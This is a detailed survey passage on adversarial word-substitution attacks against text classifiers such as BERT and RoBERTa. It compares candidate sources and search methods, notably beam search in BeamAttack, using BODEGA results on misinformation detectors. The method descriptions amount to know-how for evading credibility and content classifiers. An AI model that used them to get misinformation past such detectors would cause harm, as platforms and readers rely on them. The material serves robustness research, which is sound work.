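After finding the words that matter, the attacker needs replacements with the same meaning. The traditional source is WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) uses it in an attack called PWWS. For each word, PWWS tries every WordNet synonym in the text and picks the one that most lowers the probability of the original label. It scores each substitution by combining this drop with the word's saliency, which is the drop from replacing the word with an unknown one. It then makes the substitutions in order of score, highest first, until the label changes.

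Unlike the rankings used by TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, this ranking accounts for words that are crucial to the decision but useless to the attacker because none of their synonyms makes a difference. However, PWWS must test the synonyms of every word in the text before it makes any changes. In the BODEGA tests on news articles, it used an average of 2,052 queries per text, compared with 793 for TextFooler.

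LIME can replace the saliency step. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) describes an attack that uses LIME to find the important words and replaces them with WordNet synonyms, starting with one word and changing more if that isn't enough.

HowNet, another database, labels words with sememes, or basic units of meaning. An attack can treat words with the same sememes as interchangeable even if no thesaurus lists them as synonyms. SememePSO, one of the attacks in BODEGA, uses HowNet.

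The candidates from both databases don't depend on the sentence around the word. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (2022) points out that WordNet gives a word the same candidates in every text. Many words have several senses, so some of these candidates will be wrong. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a review that praises a play for creating "an enormous feeling of empathy for its characters". PWWS changed "feeling" to "smell" and "characters" to "eccentric". Both replacements are related to some sense of the original word, but not to the one used in the review.

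TextFooler uses word vectors. Ordinary word vectors are a poor source of synonyms because they place words close together when they occur in similar contexts, and "cheap" occurs in much the same contexts as "expensive". TextFooler uses counter-fitted vectors, which other researchers had adjusted by moving known synonyms together and known antonyms apart. For each important word, it proceeds as follows:

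1. It collects up to 50 of the nearest words, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 according to Jin and colleagues. (Morris and colleagues put the minimum at 0.5.)
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and discards those that lower the sentence-encoder similarity too far.
4. If any of the remaining candidates flips the label, it picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the probability of the original label most and moves on to the next word.

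When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity filter from the attack, BERT's accuracy on attacked film-review sentences fell from 11.5% to 6.2%, but the average similarity also fell, from 0.65 to 0.58. The filter removes the worst candidates but doesn't protect names. In a review that called computer-animated faces "very expressive", the attack replaced "expressive" with "affective" when the filter was on and "diction" when it was off. In another, which mentioned the television series *Melrose Place*, the filter blocked "melrose mise" but allowed "melrose spot".

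It also misses some replacements that match the wrong sense of a word. In a sentence about a man who "shows the ransom money" to another, TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify". The two words are close in meaning when evidence shows something, but not when a person shows somebody money.

### Candidates from a masked language model

A masked language model uses the whole sentence as context, so its suggestions usually fit the grammar and the topic. After ranking the words, BERT-ATTACK passes the complete original text through BERT once and takes the K most likely words at each position as candidates. It then works through the ranked words, trying the candidates for each, and stops as soon as one flips the label. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct label and moves to the next word.

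The original word stays in BERT's input while it makes these predictions. Li and colleagues explain the choice with the sentence "I like the cat." If "cat" were hidden, "dog" would be just as good a guess, but keeping "cat" in the input favours words close to it in meaning. This also saves time, because BERT can process all positions in one pass instead of needing a separate pass for each hidden word.

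Rare words are harder to replace because BERT splits them into pieces and predicts each piece separately. With 50 predictions per piece, a word of three pieces has 125,000 possible combinations, which BERT-ATTACK ranks by perplexity. Przybyła and colleagues switched this step off in BODEGA because it was too slow on long documents.

Li and colleagues compared their attack, BERT-ATTACK, with TextFooler on a collection of real and fake news articles that averaged 885 words. The target classifier, a fine-tuned BERT, was 97.8% accurate on the unaltered articles. TextFooler lowered its accuracy to 19.3% by changing 11.7% of the words, or roughly 100 per article. BERT-ATTACK lowered it to 15.5% by changing 1.1%, or about ten per article. Since the two attacks rank words in nearly the same way, most of the difference probably comes from the replacement words they consider and from TextFooler's stricter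 filters.

BODEGA reports results for attacks with each kind of source. The table gives the success rate, then the average semantic similarity of the successful attacks. Both are averaged over the four victims in the untargeted setting.

| Attack | Source of candidates | Hyperpartisan news | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | WordNet | 0.79 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.67 | 0.69 / 0.72 | 0.46 / 0.46 |
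| SememePSO | HowNet | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.26 / 0.47 |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| BERT-ATTACK | BERT | 0.90 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.69 | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.62 / 0.42 |
| BAE | BERT | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.21 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.69 | 0.24 / 0.42 |

Przybyła and colleagues conclude that attacks based on language models do better, and they suggest that older sources of replacement words propose less appropriate ones because they ignore context. The results on news articles fit this explanation, since both attacks that use BERT have clearly higher semantic similarity than the other three, although all five change a similarly small share of the characters. On the other three tasks the differences in similarity are small, and on rumours the BERT attacks score slightly lower. BERT-ATTACK's advantage on fact checking and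 rumours comes from flipping more decisions.

Using a language model to suggest replacements does not guarantee success. BAE also takes its candidates from BERT and can insert new words, but it flipped only 21% of the decisions on propaganda, while PWWS flipped 74% using a thesaurus. Przybyła and colleagues attribute the gap between BAE and BERT-ATTACK to small implementation details.

### Why a masked model can propose an antonym

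With the last word hidden, "The vaccine is safe" and "The vaccine is dangerous" are the same input to the model, so it must return the same list of candidates for both. That list may well include both "safe" and "dangerous".

BERT-ATTACK leaves the original word visible to BERT, which makes unrelated suggestions less likely. BERT can still suggest antonyms, because it learned words from their contexts and antonyms appear in mostly the same contexts. Li and colleagues found that BERT did not separate synonyms from antonyms, so they removed antonyms with a dictionary, but only in sentiment tasks. They acknowledge that some candidates are still antonyms or unrelated to the original word.

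Numbers and names pose a similar problem, and probably a bigger one in fact checking. A thesaurus has no synonym for 1986, so an attack that relies on one will normally leave the year alone. A language model can produce many replacements, since almost any nearby year fits the sentence. In BODEGA, BERT-ATTACK changed the date of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* from 1986 to 1987 in a claim, and changed "east" to "south" in a news article about the Syrian army retaking east Aleppo. It also replaced "homes" with "houses", which is as good a substitution as a thesaurus could offer, but the model's probabilities don't show which substitutions preserve the meaning.

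### The original BeamAttack's mixed candidates and filters

Zhu and colleagues combine the two kinds of source in the original BeamAttack. For each word, it takes the 50 best candidates from what they call a word embedding space and the 50 best that BERT predicts with the word hidden. Only the BERT candidates take the sentence into account, and they are chosen without reference to the original word. Zhu and colleagues give WordNet, HowNet and counter-fitted vectors as examples of embedding spaces but don't specify which one they used. It was probably the counter-fitted vectors, since much of the method follows TextFooler.

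Two filters then shorten the list. One removes candidates whose part of speech differs from that of the original word. The other substitutes each candidate into the text and keeps it only if the new text's cosine similarity to the original text, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, is above 0.5.

Neither filter is well suited to catching antonyms. "Safe" and "dangerous" are both adjectives, and swapping one for the other leaves the rest of the sentence intact, so the sentence vectors are likely to stay close. The threshold of 0.5 is also far below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose for their stricter version of TextFooler. A single substitution in a sentence of ordinary length will seldom lower the similarity to 0.5, so the second filter probably removes few candidates except the most disruptive ones.

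Zhu and colleagues tested the sources separately by attacking BERT on sentences from film reviews:

| Source of candidates | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding space | 89.0% | 15.3% | 81.2% | 101 |
| BERT | 93.6% | 13.1% | 82.6% | 101 |
| Both | 95.3% | 11.7% | 84.9% | 140 |

The mixed list did best on every measure except the number of queries. The first row is almost identical to the paper's result for greedy search in a separate test, so the whole comparison probably used greedy search. If so, it tests only the candidates. BERT's candidates were better than those from the embedding space, and combining the two gained another 1.7 percentage points over BERT alone.

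It isn't clear that the mixture produced this last gain. A list drawn from both sources can be twice as long as a list from one, and Li and colleagues found that BERT-ATTACK succeeded more often when it had more candidates. A fair test would have compared the mixed list with 100 candidates from BERT. Zhu and colleagues also didn't run the attack without its filters, so the filters' contribution is unknown. The higher similarity of the mixed list is some evidence that it offers better words, because there is no obvious reason a longer list of poor words would raise similarity.

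Their example with the play supports the same view, though they presumably chose a favorable one. PWWS and TextFooler each changed three words, while the original BeamAttack changed only "empathy" to "pity". The sentence still reads naturally, but pity for the characters is weaker praise than empathy with them.

### What the extended version changed

The extended BeamAttack takes its replacement candidates only from a language model. This model is RoBERTa-large, except in the attack on BERT in the COVID-19 task, which used a related model trained on tweets. The attack hides the word and takes the model's b most likely suggestions, where b is the branching factor. Depending on the task and victim, b ranged from 10 to 80, with 80 used for propaganda with RoBERTa as the victim.

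The attack does not filter candidates by part of speech or similarity. It compares meaning only at the end, when it uses BLEURT to choose among the altered texts that have already flipped the label. The filters were probably never part of this version. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, to their knowledge, nobody had used beam search in a grey-box attack, so they seem to have developed their attack without knowing about the original. Only the 2025 paper presents it as an extension.

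The original BeamAttack generates all its candidate lists from the unaltered text before the search starts, whereas the extended version queries RoBERTa again for each partly altered text. The new suggestions therefore fit the changes already made, which helps keep the text coherent. But if an early substitution changes the text's meaning, later suggestions will fit the new meaning instead of the original.

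Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warned that their approach's suggestions depend only on the context and may mean the opposite of the hidden word. They proposed filtering candidates by their similarity to that word, or asking a large language model for replacements. But they also believed that some questionable candidates, RoBERTa's suggestions "with typos and controversial connotations", accounted for part of the attack's effectiveness.

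In 6,503 successful adversarial examples, Fazla and colleagues counted the words that the attack inserted most often, including "facts" (559 times), "advertisement" (488), "caps" (301) and "nazis" (137). These can't all be synonyms of the words they replaced. The search tests every candidate on the victim classifier and ranks them by how much they change its probability. Without a filter, it will therefore pick words strongly associated with one of the classifier's labels, whether or not they make sense in the sentence.

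Fazla and colleagues also give a rough idea of how many substitutions a part-of-speech filter would have blocked. They looked at 2,130 adversarial examples in which the attack had substituted a single word and the number of part-of-speech tags had stayed the same. No tag changed in 933 of them (43.8%). At least one changed in the other 56.2%, although some of those changes were on neighbouring words or were tagging errors. A filter like the original's might therefore have blocked up to half of these substitutions. The success rate would have fallen by less than that, because the attack would often have found another candidate. Fazla and colleagues suggest such a restriction to make the texts more fluent, and expect it to reduce the number of successful attacks.

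The extended version may also keep or delete a word at any step. Keeping a word avoids a pointless change when no candidate changes the probability. The original BeamAttack does much the same by ranking the texts from the previous step alongside the newly altered ones, but it doesn't delete words. Fazla and colleagues added deletion for difficult cases where no replacement is enough, and accepted that it might damage the grammar. They suspect that deletion is a major reason why people found many of the altered texts nonsensical.

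Deletion also reduces character similarity very little. Removing "not" and a space takes four edits, which leaves a character similarity of 0.98 in a fact-checking text of average length (257 characters), even though the claim now asserts the opposite. Only the final BLEURT comparison can prevent such a change, and only if the search has also found a better alternative. Fazla and colleagues didn't run the attack without deletion, so we don't know how many of its successes depend on deletion.

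## How beam search builds an altered text

Once an attack has ranked the words and listed candidates for each, it still has to find a combination that flips the decision. It can't try them all, because W words with T candidates each give (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts, or about 10⁴¹ for a 24-word sentence with 50 candidates per word. Testing them on the victim classifier at a million per second would take roughly 3 × 10²⁷ years.

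The number of versions is manageable only when very few words change. The same sentence has 1,200 versions with one changed word, 690,000 with two and 253 million with three. Replacing one word was enough in about 2,350 of the 6,503 successful attacks that Fazla and colleagues analysed. For the rest, the attacker needs a method that finds a good combination while testing only a tiny share of them.

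### The steps

The beam is the list of texts that the search is still developing. In its basic form, the search works like this:

1. Rank the words by importance and put the original text in the beam.
2. Take the next word in the ranking. From each text in the beam, make b new texts, each with a different candidate in place of that word.
3. Submit every new text to the victim and record the probability of the original label.
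4. If a new text flips the decision, stop and return it.
5. Otherwise, keep the k new texts with the lowest probabilities as the new beam, drop the others and go back to step 2. If no words remain, the attack has failed.

Greedy search is the same procedure with k = 1. The first round takes b queries, because the beam contains only the original text, and each later round takes up to k × b. Ranking the words by masking takes another W + 1, so a search of r rounds needs at most

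W + 1 + b + (r − 1) × k × b

queries. For the 24-word sentence with b = 50 and k = 10, going through every word would take 11,575 queries. Greedy search would take 1,225.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier gives a post a 0.95 probability of being non-credible, and the threshold is 0.5. The two highest-ranked words have three candidates each. These numbers are made up for illustration:

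| Text after the first change | Probability | Probabilities after also changing the second word |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.58, 0.64, 0.69 |
| B | 0.78 | 0.46, 0.66, 0.75 |
| C | 0.90 | Not tested |

Greedy search keeps only A. After six queries, its best text scores 0.58, which the classifier still flags. A beam of two keeps A and B, uses three queries on the first word and six on the second, and finds the text that scores 0.46. Testing all the combinations would have taken 15 queries. These counts exclude the queries for ranking the words, which are the same in both searches.

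Greedy search could go on to change a third word, which would also bring it to nine queries. It might then succeed, but the post would have three changed words instead of two.

B overtakes A because the effect of the second substitution depends on the first. One candidate for the second word lowers B's probability by 0.32, while none lowers A's by more than 0.12. If every substitution lowered the probability by a fixed amount regardless of the other words, greedy search would always find the combination with the lowest probability, and a wider beam would only add queries. A wider beam can still miss a flip, as the beam of two would have if the only route to one had started from C.

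### Using gradients instead of queries

Beam search entered this field through white-box attacks. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that reads news items character by character and sorts them into four topics. Because they had the model's weights, they didn't need to test each change separately. HotFlip runs the classifier once on a text and calculates the gradients of its loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is about the correct label. From these it estimates the effect of every possible one-character replacement, or flip. For replacing one character with another at a given position,

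estimated rise in loss = gradient for the new character − gradient for the old one

The search adds up these estimates along each sequence of flips, recalculating the gradients after every flip. The beam keeps the sequences with the highest totals.

To make r flips with a beam of width k, HotFlip needs about k × r runs of the classifier, each with a gradient calculation. Testing every flip directly would multiply that number by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet. For five flips with a beam of 10, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, HotFlip needs about 50 runs, compared with about 700,000 for direct testing.

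Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam of 10 and allowed HotFlip to change up to 10% of a text's characters. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when it counted as a success only if the classifier was at least 90% confident in its wrong answer. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a sentence about the Soweto township's 100th birthday changed the classifier's label from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

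They also tried replacing whole words, on a classifier of film reviews. The new word had to have the same part of speech as the old one and a cosine similarity to it above 0.8, and they did not allow stop words to be replaced. With one or two changes per sentence, they could make only 41 adversarial examples, or 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. In one example, they replaced "good" with "terrific" in a negative review. They attribute the low number to their strict constraints.

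The gradients give only an estimate, which can be wrong. *White-to-Black* (2019) describes a slower variant, HotFlip+, that uses the gradients to discard unpromising flips and then runs the classifier on many of the rest. It used a beam of three to attack a classifier of toxic comments. A grey-box attacker can't calculate the victim's gradients and has to submit every text it wants to compare. The importance ranking and the short candidate lists reduce the number of texts it has to submit.

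### Leaving a word unchanged

A weakness of the basic procedure is that it changes one more word in every round. After five rounds, every text in the beam has five changed words, even if the third change weakened the attack. A poor early choice also affects every text built on it.

Zhao, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through An Improved Beam Search Algorithm*, dealt with this in a grey-box attack that takes its candidates from WordNet and HowNet. On short texts, their search keeps every text in the beam for the next round and adds the k best new ones. The original text is therefore always available, and the search can skip any word. However, the beam keeps growing. With k = 3, the value they chose, it holds one text in the first round, then four, seven, ten and so on.

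They compared the two procedures by attacking BERT on film-review sentences and on Yelp reviews. On both, their version with k = 1 had a higher success rate than ordinary beam search with k = 6. This result is less impressive than the values of k suggest, because their beam gains one text per round and holds six by the sixth round. Over eight words, their version would expand 36 texts and the ordinary one 43, so the two do similar amounts of work on short sentences. On long reviews, the search can run for many more rounds, and the growing beam can become much larger than six.

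Zhao and colleagues' version probably also benefited from a rule in the experiment that counted an attack as a failure if it changed more than 25% of the words. In a film-review sentence of average length (17 words), that allows four changes. Ordinary beam search must change a word in every round, so it has only four rounds to succeed, while a search that can skip words can go further down the ranking.

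Zhu and colleagues' original BeamAttack uses a form of the same idea that takes less computation. It ranks the previous round's texts alongside the new ones and keeps only the ten best, so the beam never holds more than ten texts, and the lowest probability in it can't rise from one round to the next. But each old text that survives takes a place that a new one could have had.

The extended BeamAttack can keep a word, which has nearly the same effect because an unchanged copy of the text again competes with the new texts for one of the k places.

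### One word per round or all of them

A search that follows the ranking considers only one word in each round. If the ranking is poor, the beam fills with changes to words that hardly affect the classifier's output. Some attacks avoid this by testing many positions before choosing which to change.

For long texts, Zhao and colleagues drop the ranking. Their search takes the synonyms of each content word (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs) in order of similarity. The first round tries the closest synonym of every content word, one replacement at a time, and keeps the k best texts. The second round tries the second-closest synonyms in those texts, and so on. Because most long texts are easy to flip, the search starts with an ordinary beam and uses the growing one only if that fails.

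In each round, PDBS, described in *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), can replace any word, insert a new word after it, or merge two neighbouring words into one. A text of n words thus has 3n possible gaps, and a small version of RoBERTa proposes words to fill each of them. PDBS discards proposals to which RoBERTa gives a probability of 0.005 or less, and those that lower the text's similarity to the original to 0.7 or less. It tests the rest on the victim classifier and finds the ten best changes to each text in the beam. This produces up to 100 candidate texts, of which PDBS keeps ten. It runs for at most ten rounds.

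This search must take many queries. The news items that PDBS attacked average 46 words, which makes 138 gaps. If RoBERTa produces ten acceptable words for each gap, a single text requires 1,380 queries, and a beam of ten requires 13,800 in every round after the first. The paper's main results don't include the number of queries.

The extended BeamAttack's approach is less clear, because its description and pseudocode do not match. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues write that the search replaces one word at each depth and therefore evaluates k × b texts per round after the first. But in the pseudocode, which the 2025 paper repeats with small changes, each round goes through all the important words of every text in the beam before selecting the best k.

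The published query counts fit the description much better than the pseudocode. On fact checking with RoBERTa as the victim, Fazla and colleagues used k = 60 and b = 80, and the texts average 47 words. Ranking the words and trying 80 candidates for the first one takes 128 queries. Trying 80 candidates for all 47 words would take 3,760 queries in the first round alone. The attack averaged 499 queries per text, which is plausible if it usually succeeded on the first word and about one text in 13 needed a second round of 4,800 queries. The pseudocode could produce this average only if the attack tried just five or six words per text, and it contains no such limit.

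The comparison of LIME with masking also suggests that the attack did not always test all the words in a round before dropping texts. If it had, the order of the words would have made practically no difference, yet the two rankings led to different altered texts under otherwise identical settings. The pseudocode is best read as a rough sketch, since it also has no way to stop when a text never yields enough flips, and the attack did give up on some texts.

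The pseudocode of the original BeamAttack also contains an error. Taken literally, it moves on to the next word after expanding only one text from the beam, so a wider beam would hardly affect the number of queries. But on film-review sentences, Zhu and colleagues report 650 queries per text with k = 10, and about 140 in a test that probably used greedy search. Their written description, in which every text in the beam gets the new candidates, must therefore be correct.

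### Deciding which texts to keep

Both versions of BeamAttack keep the texts that move the victim's probabilities furthest away from the original label. PDBS instead ranks texts by the probability difference, the probability of the correct label minus that of its strongest rival:

difference = p(correct label) − highest p(any other label)

The classifier's decision flips when the difference between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely other label falls below zero. Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage of guiding the search by this difference with a three-label example, in which the correct label starts at 0.64 and the others at 0.20 and 0.16. One change lowers the correct label's probability the most but leaves a difference of 0.22, because the lost probability is split between the other two labels. Another change leaves a difference of only 0.09. Greedy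 search fails in this example with either measure. A beam search of width two succeeds when guided by the difference but fails when guided by the correct label's probability.

In the experiments, switching from the correct label's probability to the difference raised the success rate from 82.0% to 98.3% on a three-label task and from 72.1% to 87.7% on a four-label task. Widening the beam from one text to ten had a similar effect, adding up to 17.6 percentage points on the four-label task.

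A credibility task has two labels, so the probability difference is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which puts the texts in the same order as p itself. The large gains from the probability difference therefore don't carry over to misinformation classifiers, and only the other parts of PDBS could make it a stronger attack on them.

HotFlip used beam search for untargeted text attacks in 2017, and Yoo and colleagues compared beam search with other search methods, without using gradients, in 2020. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe PDBS as the first untargeted text attack to use beam search.

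### When to stop and what to return

The original BeamAttack stops in the first round in which an altered text flips the classifier's decision. If several do, it returns the one most similar in meaning to the original text. The extended version continues until it has collected h successful texts and returns the one with the highest BLEURT similarity to the original. Fazla and colleagues set h to 10 in 12 of their 15 combinations of task and victim, and to 5, 20 or 30 in the others.

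Suppose that changing one word produces three texts that flip the classifier's prediction. The original version of the search chooses among those three. The extended version, with h = 10, goes on to change a second word, which may take thousands of queries. The additional texts usually contain more changes, so they are often further from the original text than the first three. They help mainly when the early flips relied on a very bad substitution, such as an antonym, and two milder changes can also flip the prediction.

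Raising h from 10 to 20 had almost no effect. In tests on RoBERTa across three tasks, with 10 to 30 texts per task, the BODEGA score changed by less than 0.01. On the COVID-19 tweets, both settings gave identical scores and took 5,505 queries per text. The round that produced the tenth success probably also produced the twentieth, since each round tested up to 1,600 texts.

A larger h also can't recover a text that the search has already dropped. In the invented example, C might have been the only one of the three texts that preserved the post's meaning. The beam of two discards it after the first round because its probability is still 0.90, so it never reaches the BLEURT comparison.

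Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest scoring the texts for similarity at every step instead. This would slow the attack down, because BLEURT would have to rate thousands of texts per round, but it wouldn't require more queries to the victim. It might well lower the success rate, since more faithful texts would displace some of those closest to a flip.

Newer attacks have applied beam search to other kinds of edit. Xia and Zhang (2025), in *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm*, replace Chinese characters. They build the search space by measuring how far each new character departs from the old one, based on how characters are formed, how they sound and how formal they are. They strictly limit both the amount of change and the shift in meaning. TREPAT (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) has a large language model rephrase the text, splits the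 result into small edits and uses beam search to combine them.

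## What beam search gains over other searches, and what it costs

Greedy search can miss a pair of changes when neither looks promising alone. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) reports the same problem in software that infers programs from examples. In published tests on text classifiers, widening the beam usually raised the success rate by less than four percentage points and took two to seven times as many queries. Letting the search try every word in each round or giving it better candidates often made a bigger difference.

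### The rival searches

TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK use greedy search and change words in order of their importance ranking. A more thorough greedy search ignores the ranking and, in each round, tries every candidate replacement for every word it hasn't yet changed. It then keeps the change that most lowers the probability of the original label. Beam search can work with or without the ranking. Both versions of BeamAttack use a ranking, while the beam search that Yoo and colleagues tested tries every word.

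A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used 60 texts and up to 20 generations. To make a new text, the attack picks two parents, favouring those closest to a flip, and takes each word at random from one parent or the other. It then picks a word at random and replaces it with the candidate that brings the text closest to a flip. The attack flipped 97% of decisions by a sentiment classifier on film reviews, compared with 52% for a baseline that only repeated the replacement step. The baseline was weak because it also picked its words at random. A successful attack took 43.5 seconds on average.

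Particle swarm optimisation also develops many texts at once, but it moves them towards the best ones found so far instead of combining them with each other. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) treats each altered text as a particle. In each round, some of its words change to match the best version of that particle so far, and some to match the best text that any particle has found. Each word has a velocity, a number that sets how likely the word is to change. Early on, particles stay mostly near their own best versions, and later they gather around the shared best. Random word replacements keep the texts from becoming too alike.

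Yoo and colleagues report how the number of queries grows for a text of W words with up to T candidates per word. In the table, k is the beam size, p the population size and g the number of rounds.

| Search | Queries grow with | Effect of doubling the text length |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked words | W × T | Doubles |
| Greedy, every word | W² × T | Quadruples |
| Beam, every word | k × W² × T | Quadruples |
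| Genetic | g × p × T | None |
| Swarm | g × p × W × T | Doubles |

The number of queries grows with the square of W when a search tries every word, because it needs up to W × T queries per text in each round and may run for W rounds. A beam search that follows a ranking, like BeamAttack, tries only one word per round, so its queries grow with k × W × T and only double when the text doubles in length. These are upper limits, and most attacks succeed long before changing every word. A genetic attack may still need more generations on a long text.

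### Tests with the same candidates and constraints

Yoo and colleagues ran the searches on the same candidates under the same constraints, so any difference in success comes from the search. These are their results against BERT on Yelp reviews. Each cell gives the success rate and the average number of queries for a successful attack.

| Search | Embedding synonyms | HowNet | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|
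| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 33.7% / 189 | 91.9% / 364 | 54.3% / 238 |
| Greedy, every word | 39.5% / 810 | 93.2% / 3,668 | 63.2% / 1,480 |
| Beam of eight, every word | 42.7% / 5,546 | 95.6% / 19,810 | 67.3% / 9,674 |
| Genetic | 37.6% / 5,098 | 89.3% / 11,015 | 62.1% / 8,257 |
| Swarm | 47.2% / 20,279 | 96.6% / 62,346 | 74.9% / 28,971 |

With embedding synonyms, beam search with a width of eight had a success rate on the reviews 9.0 percentage points higher than ranked greedy search, but it needed 29 times as many queries. Greedy search that tries every word accounts for 5.8 points of this gain, and widening the beam from one text to eight adds the other 3.2.

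The pattern holds across their 15 tests, which cover two victims, three datasets and three sources of candidates. Dropping the ranking raised the success rate of greedy search by 5.3 points on average, and widening the beam to eight added another 2.1 points. The most extreme case is BERT on film-review sentences with HowNet candidates, where greedy search succeeded on 53.6% of sentences with the ranking and 78.6% without it, and the beam of eight reached 81.2%. BeamAttack is a ranked beam search, so it misses the larger of the two gains.

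Searches that try every word also make smaller changes. On the Yelp reviews that all the searches flipped using embedding synonyms, ranked greedy search changed 6.9% of the words, greedy search without ranking changed 3.4%, and beam search with a width of eight changed 3.2%. Perplexity rose by 47%, 22% and 20% respectively. Again, most of the improvement came from dropping the ranking.

Swarm search did better than the beam of eight by 1.2 points on average, but it used about 6.3 times as many queries. The genetic algorithm used more queries than the beam of eight in 11 of the 15 tests and had a higher success rate in only one.

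Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, where it needs few enough queries to be practical. For texts longer than a few sentences, or when time is short, they prefer ranked greedy search. For an attacker who wants the highest success rate on long texts, however many queries it takes, they recommend beam search or swarm search. By this advice, beam search suits the propaganda sentences in BODEGA, and ranked greedy search suits the news articles and Twitter threads. But the advice assumes a beam search that tries every word. A ranked beam is more reasonable for long texts, although it still needs several times as many queries as ranked greedy search.

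### When the search hardly matters

Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, doubt that such benchmarks can be used to distinguish good searches from bad ones. They repeated the comparison on film reviews with and without the constraints, and added deliberately crude methods. One goes through the words in random order, tries one random replacement for each, and keeps it if it helps.

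With the constraints on, this random method succeeded on 11.5% of the reviews with about five queries, while the beam of eight succeeded on 21.8% with 175. The random method does so well because most words have few allowed substitutes. Yoo and colleagues require embedding synonyms to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and the average word in the vocabulary has only 0.72 neighbours that close. Words with at least one such neighbour still have only 2.6 on average.

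Without the constraints, each word had 50 candidates and nearly every search succeeded:

| Search | Success rate | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 99.8% | 148 | 16.4% |
| Greedy, every word | 100% | 1,112 | 9.2% |
| Beam of eight, every word | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |
| Random, repeated until a flip | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |

HowNet offers enough candidates for the searches to differ without making every attack succeed, so Berger and colleagues are too sweeping when they conclude that the tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for meaningful research on search methods. But their results are a good guide to the extended BeamAttack, which doesn't filter its candidates and nearly always succeeds. A better search can't raise its success rate much, and can only find a way to change the classifier's prediction while altering less of the text.

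### Beam search against swarm search on long and short texts

Zang and colleagues reported larger gains from swarm search than Yoo and colleagues later found. Against BERT on film-review sentences with HowNet candidates, swarm search succeeded in 91.2% of attacks, compared with 74.8% for the greedy search from PWWS. Swarm search succeeded in only 80.9% with WordNet synonyms, which supplied about three candidates per word, compared with about 11 from HowNet.

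Zhao and colleagues then gave the same synonyms to all of these searches and to their own improved beam search, with k = 3. Against BERT, they obtained:

| Search | Long reviews (IMDB) | Single sentences (SST-2) |
|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 94.7% / 3,009 | 79.9% / 307 |
| Genetic | 99.8% / 6,914 | 87.1% / 356 |
| Swarm | 99.8% / 5,246 | 90.9% / 392 |
| Improved beam | 100% / 1,313 | 91.6% / 403 |

Beam search and swarm search were about equally successful, and with 1,000 texts the small differences could be due to chance. Beam search needed only a quarter as many queries as swarm search on long reviews, but no fewer on single sentences.

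The saving on long reviews probably comes largely from the way Zhao and colleagues try every content word's closest synonym first, which can turn up an easy flip without working through any word's full list of candidates. Beam search changed slightly more of the text than swarm search, 3.7% of the words compared with 3.4%. Zhao and colleagues also tried different beam sizes and found that the success rate had almost stopped rising at k = 2.

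The BODEGA tests on misinformation classifiers are a less direct comparison, because each attack used its own source of candidates. The genetic algorithm did best on propaganda, where it flipped 84% of decisions with 887 queries per sentence. BERT-ATTACK, a ranked greedy search, flipped 72% with 76 queries. On news articles, BERT-ATTACK flipped 90% with 910 queries, while the genetic algorithm flipped 81% with 1,741. Przybyła and colleagues conclude that very extensive searches find good adversarial examples only for short texts. However, the genetic algorithm takes its candidates from word vectors and BERT-ATTACK takes them from BERT, so the genetic algorithm's weaker result on news may not be due to its search.

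Other methods update their estimate of which words matter as the attack runs, instead of ranking the words once at the start. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* does this with Bayesian optimisation and reports higher success rates than earlier attacks, with fewer queries and fewer changed words.

### How much of the original BeamAttack's success comes from the beam

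Zhu and colleagues compared the original BeamAttack (k = 10) with published attacks on BERT. On film-review sentences, BeamAttack succeeded on 97.9%, swarm search on 92.5% and TextFooler on 90.5%. BeamAttack also changed the fewest words, 9.7% compared with TextFooler's 20.9%. It used 650 queries per text, more than TextFooler's 114 but far fewer than swarm search's 5,125. On the longer IMDB reviews, the gap in success was smaller (91.6% against 88.8%), and BeamAttack used 2,136 queries to TextFooler's 537.

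The abstract credits BeamAttack with an improvement of up to 7% over greedy search on the film-review sentences. That is the gap between BeamAttack and TextFooler, and the two attacks also use different candidates. Only the test in which Zhu and colleagues varied the beam size and left the rest alone isolates the search:

| Beam size | Success rate | Words changed | Similarity | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
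| 1 (greedy) | 89.0% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 101 |
| 2 | 90.6% | 15.3% | 82.0% | 150 |
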